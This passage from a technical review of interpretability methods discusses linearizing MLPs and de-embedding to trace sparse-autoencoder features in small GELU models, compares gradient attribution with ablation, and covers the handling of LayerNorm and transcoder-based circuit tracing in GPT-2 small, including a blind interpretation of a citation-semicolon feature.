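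The plain quotation mark `'` also ranks high for head 0, but it contributed little in the example because the head barely attended to it. Its attention score from `('` was 51.15 before the softmax, compared with 63.86 for `':`. Softmax exponentiates the scores to turn them into shares of attention, so a gap of 12.7 would give `':` more than 300,000 times the share. An OV ranking shows what a head would pass on if it attended to a token. In this case, the team did not study what determines where head 0 attends, beyond comparing these two scores.

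Head 3's top token was "Illustration", which has no evident connection with code. When the team put it into a few test prompts, it had no effect, and they suspect its ranking is an artifact of the linear approximation. De-embedding therefore produced two surprising results for this feature, but only one held up when tested, and nothing in the ranking distinguished it from the other.

### "It is" and the tokens before it

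Feature 4542 fires on "is" when the previous token is "it" or "It", often with punctuation before the pronoun. Its highest logit weights are for "advis", "advised", "conceivable" and "recommended", which fit impersonal phrases like "it is advised that".

Two words in a row are the simplest case of a feature that needs attention, since only a head can bring in the previous word. The trace matches this. On the direct path, "is" has the highest de-embedding score. Head 0 supplies the other half, and its top three tokens are all variants of "it". The team tried several prompts and recorded how strongly the feature fired:

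| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| ". It is" | 1.903 |
| "It is" | 1.820 |
| ", it is" | 1.733 |
| "undes it is" | 1.626 |
| "stitial it is" | 1.521 |
| "then it is" | 1.390 |
| ". It are" | 0.151 |

"Are" came second in the direct-path ranking, so it should activate the feature. The last row shows that it does after "It", though at only 8% of the strength of "is".

The prompts with "undes" and "stitial" come from head 1. Direct attribution gave this head a smaller role, partly through punctuation, but its top twenty tokens are all fragments with no visible link to the feature. Putting two of them before "it is" raised the activation by 17% and 9% compared with "then it is". The team counts these as adversarial prompts. The evidence is thin because the only baseline is "then". If "then" suppresses the feature, many random fragments would seem to activate it by comparison. A fair test would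 compare head 1's top tokens with fragments from the middle of its ranking.

The full stop is the reverse of the previous case, where the quotation mark's high OV score was not enough. Adding a full stop before "It is" raised the activation from 1.820 to 1.903, and the activating examples suggest that punctuation matters, but the full stop ranks only 9,097th for head 1. The team did not explain this. That rank is still within the top fifth of the vocabulary, and a head's contribution is the OV score multiplied by the attention share, so a middling score could be enough if head 1 attends heavily to punctuation. The effect might also come through other heads.

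The direct-path ranking made sense when the team froze LayerNorm, with "is" at the top. When they also took the gradient through LayerNorm, most of the top tokens made no sense, although "Is" came second. Nanda suggested that this happened because LayerNorm rescales the stream to a fixed length. Lengthening the stream in the direction it already points therefore changes nothing, so the gradient has no component in that direction.

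Suppose the feature detects "is" along the direction (1, 0), and the stream is (3, 1), which is already mostly "is". Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along the stream leaves (0.1, −0.3), which points mostly along the negative second axis. In a small model, where one token's embedding can make up much of the stream, the gradient may therefore lose the direction the feature detects.

This was surprising because Dunefsky and Cohan had found that LayerNorm hardly affects such directions. In their tests, directions computed with and without it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. They also proved that, for a stream of 512 dimensions, the average angle between the two is below about 5 degrees. But the proof assumes a direction chosen at random, without regard to the stream, and a feature that detects the current token violates that assumption whenever it fires.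 A readable ranking also doesn't establish which treatment is right. When the team later compared attributions for this feature with ablations, the version that took the gradient through LayerNorm matched well and the frozen version failed.

### A wrong answer about attention

Feature 10996 fires on `'t` at the end of words like "doesn't" and "won't", and more weakly on misspellings such as "dont". De-embedding the direct path gives `'t` first, then "wont", "didnt", "not" and "Not". These results are the most readable of the four cases and suggest that the feature simply detects one token and its near-synonyms. The logit weights would not have revealed this, because they favour "s" and punctuation followed by a quotation mark, neither of which is common after `'t` in the feature's activating examples.

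If the feature detects a single token, attention should contribute little to it, and direct attribution supported this. On one example, the heads' contributions from the text summed to 0.34, excluding the attention layer's bias and the contribution from the marker that opens every prompt. Head 1 contributed slightly through `'t` itself.

The team then checked with resample ablation, a form of patching. They took a prompt on which the feature fires and replaced its attention output with that from a prompt on which the feature does not fire. The feature's activation changed by 1.12, more than three times the attributed amount. They concluded that linearization had been misleading.

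The two-neuron model, where attribution gave attention a contribution of 1, shows how this can happen. Replacing attention's output of (0, 1) with (0, 0) leaves the stream at (2, 0), where both neurons output 0. The score falls from 3 to 0, so attention contributes 3 by this test. The gradient understated its role because, around x₀, each unit of attention output adds 4 to the score through neuron 1 and subtracts 3 through neuron 2, for a net effect of 1. As the output shrinks, neuron 2 switches off a third of the way down, and after that the score falls by 4 per unit.

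The team offers nonlinearity of this kind as one possible explanation. Another is that the two numbers measure different things. The attributed 0.34 measures what attention contributed on this prompt, while the swap also introduces a substitute output that may suppress the feature. If the MLP were linear and the substitute contributed −0.78, the swap would change the score by 0.34 + 0.78 = 1.12 with no approximation error. The marker at the start of the prompt could also add to the gap, since the attribution left it out and the swap did not. Attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two attention outputs, would have given a prediction for the same swap. The case study reports no such figure, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from linearization.

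Nonlinearity is still a plausible cause, since gradients fail in this way elsewhere. Nanda found that gradient estimates in the twelve-layer GPT-2 small were good for the outputs of single heads and most layers but poor for the residual stream as a whole. He expects them to work best for changes that are small relative to the rest of the stream. In a one-layer model, the MLP's input is little more than an embedding plus the attention output, so replacing all of the attention output is a large change. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure in which attribution patching misses important components.

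LayerNorm may explain less of the gap between gradient estimates and real patching than one would guess. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small brought gradient estimates no closer to real patching. The model and task were different, but the result suggests looking at the other nonlinear parts.

For exploratory work, Nanda considers misses like this one more harmful than false alarms. The false alarm on "Illustration" took the team a few test prompts to check. Researchers usually don't test a component that scores near zero, and the team found the 't case only because they ran the ablation anyway.

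The role of attention in this feature is still unknown. One obvious possibility is that it brings in information about the first half of the word, the "don" or "won" before `'t`. Activating examples cannot test this, because `'t` almost never appears without a first half. The swap cannot test it either, because it replaced everything that attention brought from the prompt at once. Nanda recommends comparing prompts that differ in a single detail. Here that could mean running the model on "doesn't" and on `'t` after an unrelated fragment, with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

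### "Is" in religious text, and a general pattern

Feature 4958 also fires on "is", and sometimes on other forms of "to be", but in passages about theology and politics. It is the same kind of feature as those Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose. Its logit weights do little to clarify what it represents, since the top tokens include "rael", which would complete "israel", and "manifested", but also "aroused" and "assertEquals", a command from software testing.

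The trace backwards is much clearer. On the direct path, "is" ranks first, followed by other forms of the verb. The heads that matter are 0 and 4. Head 0 attends from "is" to itself and reinforces the direct path, and its top tokens are words like "be", "was" and "is". Head 4 attends to the surrounding text. In the team's examples, its contribution came from "spirit", "Plato" and the "ism" of words like "fundamentalism". The top tokens in its OV ranking include "mythology", "soul", "existential", "Death", "Divine" and "urrection".

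A head's output is an average over the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Head 4 therefore works roughly like a topic detector, adding more to the score when it attends to more words of this kind or attends to them more strongly. The evidence for the religious half of the label is good, but the political half rests mostly on the activating examples. None of the tokens quoted from head 4's ranking is plainly political, although "urrection" could be the end of "insurrection" as well as "resurrection".

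This is the most coherent of the four explanations but also one of the least tested. The case study includes no test of whether the feature responds when "mythology" or "soul" is inserted into a prompt, and no swap of head 4's output. When the team later compared attributions with ablations for all four features, the two agreed less well for this one than for the first three.

The team uses this case to propose a general mechanism for features that fire on one token in a certain context. The direct path detects the token, and a few attention heads detect the context by responding to words with related meanings. The `('` feature fits this mechanism, with heads 0 and 3 responding to code punctuation. The "it is" feature also fits, with a single word as its context. It is less clear whether the 't feature fits, because the purpose of its attention input is unknown. The mechanism could also explain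 how the Arabic feature in the previous section recognises the second byte of a character, with a head bringing over the first byte, but nobody has traced this.

Part of this pattern comes from the method. Linearization replaces the MLP with a weighted sum, and the residual stream in a one-layer model is a sum of the embedding and the heads' outputs, so any feature will come out as a direct path plus some heads. The method did not guarantee two of the findings, that only one or two heads supply most of the context and that most of their top tokens have something in common.

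The method also cannot show how the neurons combine information about the token and the context. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a feature for a token in a context is more than the sum of its parts, whereas linearization treats the parts as additive. Checking this would require the feature's score before the ReLU on four prompts, one for each combination of the token and the context being present or absent. If the context raises the score by the same amount whether or not the token is "is", the neurons are only adding. The published prompts for "it is" cover some of these combinations, but none has "is" without "it".

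## A Python-dictionary feature in a two-layer model, and the limits of linear approximation

The researchers who studied the four GELU-1L cases also tried linearization on a two-layer model, GELU-2L, where a feature of the second MLP can depend on the first MLP as well as on attention and the embeddings. They chose a feature that fires on the quotation mark opening a value in a Python dictionary, as in `{'name': '`, where the token `'` comes straight after `':`. They picked it because it came early in the list of frequently firing features, not because it looked easy. The feature's highest logit weights are for "Male" and "Female", which could complete `{'gender': '`, and most of its other top tokens begin with a capital letter.

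### Eight paths to one feature

In a one-layer model, information reaches the MLP either directly from the embedding or through attention. Each additional layer adds an attention layer and an MLP, and information can pass through or bypass each of them, which quadruples the number of paths. GELU-2L therefore has eight paths into its second MLP, even if each attention layer counts as a single step. By the same count, a 12-layer model has more than 8 million paths into its last MLP.

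To follow a path through both MLPs, the team linearized the second and then the first, expecting the errors to compound. De-embedding gave these rankings:

| Path into the second MLP | Among the top tokens | Rank of the expected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | "inex", "έ", "immer" | `'` is 159th |
| Embedding, then first MLP | `=”`, `':'`, `="` | `'` is 102nd |
| First-layer head 2 | `Î`, `)=\`, `))**(` | `:"` and `:'` are 4th and 5th |
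| First-layer head 2, then first MLP | `':`, `":`, `'):` | `':` is 1st |

None of the top ten tokens on the direct path makes sense. The team had taken the gradient at a single example, so to test whether that was the cause, they averaged the gradients from the 100 strongest examples. The expected token rose to 87th, but the top tokens still included "corro", "deton" and "VERY". The two rankings shared 119 of their top 200 tokens, compared with about one expected by chance, so the odd tokens are not just noise from one prompt.

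The team then tested some of them by path patching, which changes what one component receives along one path. In this test, the second MLP received the embedding of a different token, while every other component still received `'`. Substituting "corro" raised the feature's activation by 0.108. On this path the model does respond slightly more to a meaningless fragment than to the right token, though the effect is small for a feature that reaches 4.535 on the bare prompt `': '`.

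"VERY" behaved differently. When the team moved the embedding gradually from `'` towards "VERY", the activation rose at first, as the gradient predicted, then levelled off and fell. They explained this by noting that embeddings form a discrete set. The model never receives an embedding halfway between two tokens, so a slope measured at one token may poorly predict the activation at another. Nanda had earlier given the same reason for expecting gradient estimates to work badly at the embedding.

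The second layer may get the token's identity mainly from the first MLP. Nanda thinks the first MLP of GPT-2 small largely serves as an extended embedding, which later layers use instead of the original embedding. He links this to GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so it may not apply to GELU-2L.

However, the ranking through the first MLP fits the idea. Its top tokens all introduce a value, as in `id="main"`, and `':'` combines in one token what the feature usually detects across two. This suggests that the feature represents the start of a value however the tokenizer splits the text. One of the feature's weaker activating examples involves `="`, but the team reports no test with `':'`.

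Attention supplies information about the preceding token, mostly through head 2 in the first layer, which attends from `'` back to `':`. The head's attention score for `':` drops steeply when that token is more than one position back, so in this context the head mostly attends to the previous token.

The head's rankings again mix sensible and strange tokens. The top-ranked token, `Î`, did not activate the feature when placed before `'`, while `))**(` activated it at 1.038, about a quarter of the strength that `':` produces. "Perhaps", which ranked fourth on the path through head 2 and the first MLP, activated the feature at 0.787. These prompts ran through the whole model, so they do not show which path produced the activation.

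The remaining four paths run through the second attention layer, and the team barely explored them. That layer's total contribution was negative, mostly because of its bias, a constant vector it adds regardless of the text. The team could not interpret the rankings for the layer's heads. However, attribution had also made attention look unimportant in the 't case, and ablation contradicted that result.

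### Dense links between features

The team also tried to explain the Python feature through first-layer features instead of tokens. If n is the feature's direction in the residual stream, found by linearizing the second MLP, and dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i in the first MLP's autoencoder, then

cᵢ = n · dᵢ

estimates how much the Python feature's score rises per unit of activity in feature i. The team hoped that a handful of features would stand out. Instead, 512 of the 16,384 scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, and they concluded that the links are dense.

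The count alone is weak evidence for that. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie that far above the mean, which here would be 373 features. With 16,384 decoder vectors in 512 dimensions, thousands of small accidental overlaps are unavoidable, and a few strong links on top of them could produce a similar count. The scores also don't account for how often each first-layer feature fires, so a feature can have a high score but contribute nothing to the cases of interest because it never fires on Python code.

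The highest-scoring individual feature, feature 81, fires on almost the same thing as the Python feature, a `'` after `':`. The first MLP therefore already detects the pattern, and the second-layer feature looks partly like a copy, though one often fires strongly where the other fires weakly. Another high-scoring feature fires on `="`, and a third fires on a token that the team's software displayed as gibberish.

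An earlier study of Pythia-70M had found much simpler links, with many features nearly linear across an MLP. It used autoencoders trained on the activations before and after each MLP and fitted functions to predict the output features from the input features. On average, a small neural network predicted better than a linear map, but for most features the difference was below a threshold described in the study as somewhat arbitrary. The worst exceptions were mostly features with very large activations that fire on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break.

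The study then refitted the linear maps with a penalty on the weights, which left some very short formulas. One output feature came out as

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

where each word stands for an input feature that fires on it. The output feature fires on all three words, about half as strongly on "young", so it works roughly like a logical OR. A second formula was 0.68 times a feature for words like "said" minus 0.21 times a feature for the same words shortly after a quotation. The study treats this as "said, but not after a quotation". For the subtraction to cancel completely, however, the second feature would have to fire more than three times as strongly as the first.

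These formulas do not contradict the GELU-2L result, because a short formula can predict a feature well without describing how the model computes it. The study fitted the formulas' weights to data and describes the work as correlational. If two input features nearly always fire together, the penalty favours keeping only one, even if the MLP uses both. The GELU-2L scores come from the model's own weights and gradient, and no penalty pushes them towards zero.

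The GELU-2L team suggested training autoencoders at different layers together, with an incentive for sparse links between their features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for the input and output of a single MLP in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. Their autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features on each side, so any token has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 links between active features. A link's strength is the derivative of the output feature with respect to the input feature, and the table of these derivatives is the Jacobian. Ordinary autoencoders gave dense links even among active features. Adding a penalty on the links' total size made them far sparser and the reconstruction slightly less accurate.

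Such a penalty could have succeeded just by shrinking every link. To check, Farnik and colleagues compared two kinds of measure. Those that depend on all the links fell, while those that depend mostly on the few largest stayed roughly level, as expected if the small links had vanished and the large ones survived. Links were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that training produces some of the structure.

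Density therefore depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary. But sparse links are not necessarily informative. One of the strongest links in Pythia-410M joins two features that both seem to fire just before `'t`, on fragments such as "didn" and "couldn". Like feature 81 and the Python feature, they appear to be near-duplicates, and the link mostly shows that the MLP passes the information on.

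### Testing the approximation

All these results depend on gradients, so the team tested in several experiments how far the gradients can be trusted. If an MLP were linear, adding a fixed vector to its input would raise a feature's score by the same amount on every prompt. The team took the direction they had found for the 't feature at a strongly activating example and added it at the last word of five versions of "The quick brown fox ...", each with a different last word. They also computed a new gradient at each of those words and measured its cosine similarity to the gradient at "doesn't".

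| Last word | Score before | Score after | Gain | Similarity, LayerNorm frozen | Similarity, gradient through LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The direction produces a gain on every word, but the gain on "dont" is more than twice the gain on "testing". The closer a word already is to activating the feature, the larger the gain and the better the gradients agree.

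The Python feature shows the same pattern. The team took gradients at 48 examples across the range of its scores. The average similarity between two gradients was 0.70 among the 24 strongest examples and 0.31 among the 24 weakest. Between strong and weak examples it was only 0.11, meaning the gradients were nearly perpendicular. The similarities jumped at about the point where the feature starts to fire, although the gradient leaves out the autoencoder's ReLU. The team suspects that inputs that activate a feature lie in a cluster where the MLP behaves similarly.

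They suggest averaging the gradient over many strong examples to get one stable direction per feature. This seems reasonable, but a cosine similarity of 0.70 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, so a direction taken from one strong example approximates only roughly the directions from other strong examples.

In a more direct test, the team added each first-layer feature's decoder vector to the second MLP's input, one at a time, and compared the change in the Python feature's score with the prediction cᵢ. The predictions were very accurate on `{'name': '`, where the Python feature fires strongly, but failed on `{'name': testing testing`, where it does not fire. The scores behind the 512 links therefore show which first-layer features raise the Python feature once it is on, but not which ones would turn it on.

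Finally, for all five features, the team compared attributions with zero ablation, which sets the embedding or the attention output to zero and measures the change in the feature. They used the 200 strongest examples and another 200 spread evenly over the range of activation. The results depended on how they treated LayerNorm:

| Feature | Agreement with ablation | Better treatment of LayerNorm |
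|---|---|---|
| `('` | Strong on both sets | Little difference |
| "it is" | Strong | Gradient through it; freezing fails completely |
| `'t` | Good | Gradient through it |
| "is" in religious text | Decent, but weaker | Freezing, on the evenly spread set |
| Python dictionary | Decent on the strongest examples, much worse on the rest | Freezing, slightly |

The table measures agreement by correlation across examples, so the good result for `'t` can be consistent with the earlier swap of attention outputs, where attribution gave 0.34 but the feature changed by 1.12. Attributions that were all a third of the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it.

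### Should LayerNorm count as a constant?

The team recommends freezing LayerNorm where possible. Their ablation results don't clearly support this, since freezing did better for two features, worse for two others and about the same for the fifth. The advice rests mainly on the similarity scores above and on the readable de-embedding for "it is", neither of which measures accuracy. Similarity scores can be high because the direction leaves out something that varies between prompts.

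A small example shows how each treatment can go wrong. Suppose LayerNorm only rescales the stream to length 1, and the feature's score is the first entry of the result. The embedding is (3, 0) and attention adds (0, 1), so the stream is (3, 1), with length √10, and the score is 3/√10 = 0.949. Without attention, the stream would be (3, 0) and the score would rise to 1, so attention's true effect is −0.051. Without the embedding, the score would be 0.

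| Part of the stream | Effect measured by removal | Attribution, LayerNorm frozen | Attribution, gradient through LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (3, 0) | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.095 |
| Attention (0, 1) | −0.051 | 0 | −0.095 |

Freezing LayerNorm gets the embedding's effect exactly right but misses that attention lowers the score by taking up part of the normalized vector's fixed length. The gradient through LayerNorm captures attention's negative effect but overstates it, and it understates the embedding's effect tenfold. The attributions in the last column always sum to zero because scaling the whole residual stream leaves the score unchanged, so they cannot be shares of the score. Which method matches ablation better depends on the feature and on the parts removed, which may be why the results differ across the five features.

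Nanda considers freezing principled if the model does not use LayerNorm for meaningful computation, and badly wrong if it does. He expects the choice to matter less for small components of a large stream, since these are usually nearly perpendicular to the stream as a whole. Even so, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found errors in a larger model, GPT-2 small, when it compared the frozen estimate of each attention head's direct effect on the output with the true direct effect. The average error was 49% of the average effect, compared with zero in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

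Freezing has nevertheless remained common. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary gradients with modified rules for passing importance backwards through a network. On a task where GPT-2 Large must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, ordinary gradient estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, and the modified rules raised it to 0.956. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of these rules that treats both LayerNorm's divisor and the attention shares as constants. RelP's rules also change how importance passes through the neurons, so the improvement does not show that freezing LayerNorm helps.

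### Where the approximation can be trusted

Linearization is most reliable for a small change to an input on which the feature already fires strongly. Farnik and colleagues found this on a much larger scale in Pythia-410M. They lowered one active input feature by 1, where a typical activation is 2.5, and measured the effect on one active output feature. The derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In most of the failures they examined in Pythia-70M, the derivative was near zero but the output feature changed a lot, because it was close to its threshold and switched off. Their training makes the MLP more linear in terms of the learned features, so the approximation would probably be somewhat less accurate for ordinary autoencoders.

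When the feature is off, the gradient gives a poor approximation, perhaps because it is close to zero for neurons that are firmly off, even if a larger change would turn them on. Nanda notes that a linear estimate can miss an important component entirely when a neuron moves from a flat region of its activation function to a steep one.

Large changes are risky even when the feature is on. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of changing an activation by δ as

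true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient itself changes. They found that the error comes mainly from the network after the changed component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. For the swap in the 't case, that would mean LayerNorm and the MLP. Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a warning score. A value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate, and the score is available without running the real patch.

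The warning score can miss sudden switches. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the gradient gave attention a contribution of 1, but its actual contribution, measured by removing it, was 3. ReLU neurons have no curvature except at the point where they switch, so the warning score would be zero. The GELU neurons in the case studies switch smoothly, so the warning score is more likely to detect the change. Zhang and Wang also have a version that recomputes the gradient at several points along the way. With three equal steps, the slopes in the two-neuron example are 1, 4 and 4, which average to the correct value of 3.

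The main difficulty for reverse-engineering is that the gradient works best where the feature is already on, but the aim is to learn what turns it on. De-embedding can still suggest candidates, such as the Hindi letter, but checking each one requires running the real model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda soon turned to transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

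## Transcoder features in GPT-2 small: citation semicolons and later years

Linearizing an MLP gives a different result on every prompt because its gradient changes with its input. A transcoder avoids gradients by replacing the MLP with a sparse network trained to imitate it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda turned this idea into a method for tracing features and applied it to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. Other researchers had already suggested transcoders, and Ge and colleagues studied them at about the same time.

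The transcoder takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

These are the equations of a sparse autoencoder, with z as the list of feature activations. Only the target is different. An autoencoder tries to rebuild its own input, while a transcoder tries to produce what the MLP would have produced from that input. The training loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

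With an autoencoder trained on an MLP's output, a backward trace stops at a feature because thousands of neurons separate the feature from its causes. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector at the MLP's input and a decoder vector at its output, so the trace can continue into earlier layers.

### What stays the same on every prompt

Suppose feature i in an early layer fires with activation zᵢ. It adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is its decoder vector. Feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector eⱼ. At the same token, feature i therefore contributes

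zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the score of feature j. The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. The product dᵢ · eⱼ does not, since training has fixed both vectors. The scores for the Python-dictionary feature in GELU-2L had nearly the same form, but there the direction of the later feature was a gradient, which changed from one prompt to the next.

The paper motivates this with surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature, without revealing whether English surnames would do so too. In an invented model with two stream dimensions, let the later feature's encoder vector be (2, 1):

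| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Fixed product | Prompt A: activation | Prompt A: contribution | Prompt B: activation | Prompt B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| English surnames | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Years | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The column of fixed products shows that English surnames, as well as Polish ones, would activate the later feature, and it shows this without anyone having to run a prompt that contains an English surname. Someone who saw only prompt A would conclude that the feature responds specifically to Polish surnames.

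Attention heads fit into the same scheme. If a head at position t gives a share A of its attention to position s, then feature i at position s contributes

A × zᵢ × (dᵢ · (W_O W_V)ᵀeⱼ)

The last factor is again fixed, and the first two depend on the prompt. As in the earlier traces, the attention shares and LayerNorm's divisor are treated as constants. On the direct path, holding the divisor constant has little effect on a ranking, because the same divisor applies to everything that feeds feature j at a given token.

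Like the scores in GELU-2L, fixed products ignore how often a feature fires. An earlier write-up of the project, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), includes a small test of this. The team ranked earlier features by their fixed products with a later feature, then by their average contribution to it on real text, and counted how many features the two lists shared. For one pair of layers, the lists shared 60% of their top ten and 44% of their top fifty. For another pair, the figures were 30% and 14%. These overlaps are far above chance in a dictionary of this size, but the weights alone would have been a poor guide to which earlier features usually contribute most to the later one.

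### How closely the transcoders imitate the MLPs

The factorization holds for the transcoder, but it holds for GPT-2 only as far as the transcoder is a good substitute for the MLP. The team replaced one MLP at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 3.2 million tokens of web text. For the same number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, both in GPT-2 small and in two larger Pythia models. The comparison may have favoured transcoders, because the team tuned the learning rate only on them. However, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the Gemma Scope project found transcoders strictly worse than autoencoders across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

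Replacing a single layer is also a lenient test, because the loss of GPT-2 small does not rise much even if the MLP in layer 8 always outputs its average. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs with transcoders at once, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, so the geometric mean of the probability the model gave the correct next token fell by about half. The traces below use activations from the original model, not the one with replaced MLPs, and use the transcoders only for attribution.

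To compare how readable the features are, the team judged 50 transcoder features from Pythia-410M and 50 features from an autoencoder trained on the same MLP's input, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. Of these, 6 of the 41 transcoder features seemed to fire on one token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the 38 autoencoder features.

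### Searching for paths

The search has to discard most of the millions of paths into a late layer as it goes. For example, a researcher might want to know why feature T fires and keep two paths at each step.

Three earlier features feed T directly. A contributes 5, B contributes 3 and C contributes 1, so the researcher drops C and repeats the search on A and B. A's contribution is 5 because it fires at 2.5 and has a fixed product of 2 with T. Feature D supplies 2 of that 2.5 and feature E supplies 0.5, so the path D → A → T carries 2 × 2 = 4 and E → A → T carries 0.5 × 2 = 1. B fires at 3 and has a fixed product of 1 with T. Feature F supplies 2.5 of that 3 and feature G supplies 0.5, so F → B → T carries 2.5 and G → B → T carries 0.5. The researcher keeps the two largest paths, D → A → T and F → B → T.

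The search continues until the paths reach a chosen length, then merges them into one graph. Extra nodes stand for the transcoders' errors, the biases and the paths that the search dropped.

Because the search is greedy, it never returns to a link it has dropped. If D also acted on T through C and a dozen other weak features, the graph would understate D's importance, however large their combined effect. In a study of a feature that fires mostly on "caught", Dunefsky and colleagues found that the search missed some of what the model was doing.

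### A feature interpreted without reading its text

In the GELU-1L case studies, the researchers knew what each feature fired on before they traced it. This makes it easy to accept a head whose top tokens fit their expectations and to explain away one whose top tokens don't. A researcher who already knows the answer will tend to ignore any false leads the method produces, and so overrate it.

To guard against this, the team interpreted several features blind, under three rules:

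1. They could not see the tokens of any prompt, and could refer to a prompt only by its number in the dataset.
2. They could run the model on those hidden prompts and look at which features were active and how they were connected.
3. They could use anything that depends only on the weights, including de-embeddings.

The best-documented study concerns feature 355 in layer 8, the ninth of GPT-2's twelve layers. The team did not choose this feature for looking easy. The paper describes its blind features as randomly selected, and the earlier write-up specifies that 355 was the 300th live feature in the dictionary, after the team had already examined the 100th and 200th with their examples in view.

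The team started from the feature's strongest prompts and chose token 37 of text 5701, where the feature fires at 11.91. The path search pointed to that token and to several before it:

| Position | Contributing features | Tokens that drive them most | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 16632 and 9188 in layer 0, 11831 in layer 6 | Variants of ";" | Semicolon |
| 36 | 13196 in layer 0 | 1973, 1971, 1967, 1966 | Year |
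| 35 | 21046 in layer 6 | "kowski", "chenko", "Burnett", "Hawkins" | Surname |
| 31 | 10109 in layer 0 | "(" | Opening bracket |

De-embedding was enough for the layer-0 features. For the layer-6 features, the team first found the layer-0 features with the largest fixed products with them, then de-embedded those. Feature 11831 led to the same two semicolon features. Feature 21046 led to one layer-0 feature for pieces of Eastern European surnames and another for English surnames.

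Together, the clues suggested an opening bracket, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The team guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations. A second hidden prompt gave a similar pattern and a slight contribution from a feature whose top tokens include "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" (an academic publisher).

They then looked at the text, which confirmed the guess. The strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which was the prompt they had traced, and "(Robinson et al., 1984; Starkstein et al., 1988)".

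One detail of the trace was slightly wrong. The traced citation has a comma between the name and the year, so if the semicolon is token 37 and the year is token 36, token 35 must be the comma. The layer-6 feature was therefore active on the comma after the surname, not on the surname itself. The team had interpreted this feature from its fixed products, which show what would activate it in general, rather than from what was active at that position. The mistake did not affect the overall guess, which did not depend on the exact position, but it could have caused an error in a case where word order mattered more.

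The guess was also too narrow. Dunefsky and colleagues note that the weaker examples include semicolons in bracketed phrases other than citations. They suggest that tracing some weaker prompts might have revealed this. The strongest examples of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were misleading in the same way.

### Stricter rules and a wrong guess

The rules leave a loophole. Most layer-0 features respond to a single token, so anyone who knows which of them are active at a position can de-embed them and nearly read the hidden text. The team found the semicolon, the year and the bracket in the citation study this way. For most of the other studies, they therefore did not allow themselves any information about which layer-0 features were active on a prompt. They could still de-embed layer-0 features that had large fixed products with a later feature.

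The paper is inconsistent about how many studies there were. It first mentions nine, then states that six of the eight were restricted.

Despite the loophole, the correct guess about feature 355 is good evidence that the traces identify what drives a feature, because the possible guesses are so varied that one would rarely be right by luck. But the team judged its own work, and a list of strong examples can make a partly correct description look complete.

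Some features are also harder than others to identify without seeing their examples. Guessing that a feature fires on "caught" is fairly easy if one token dominates its de-embedding. Dunefsky and colleagues failed to work out what one "local-context" feature did until they saw its examples, which showed that it fires on economic statistics. No single word marks a passage as economic statistics, so the evidence is probably spread over many small contributions, which a search that keeps only the strongest paths would handle badly.

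*Circuit Insights* (2025) introduces WeightLens, a later automated method that interprets transcoder features from their weights alone, without a dataset or a language model to write the explanations. It has a similar weakness in that it does not capture context-dependent features well. The paper's companion method, CircuitLens, goes back to using data.

### Completing a war with a later year

The second case starts from a behaviour instead of a feature. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with two digits greater than 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, had already traced this ability to particular heads and neurons, so the transcoder results can be compared with their findings.

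They measured the behaviour with a probability difference. If the start year ends in YY and the model gives probability p_y to each two-digit continuation y, the score is

Σ p_y for y > YY − Σ p_y for y ≤ YY

A model that always chose a later year would score 1. GPT-2 small scored 0.817 on average over 10,000 prompts.

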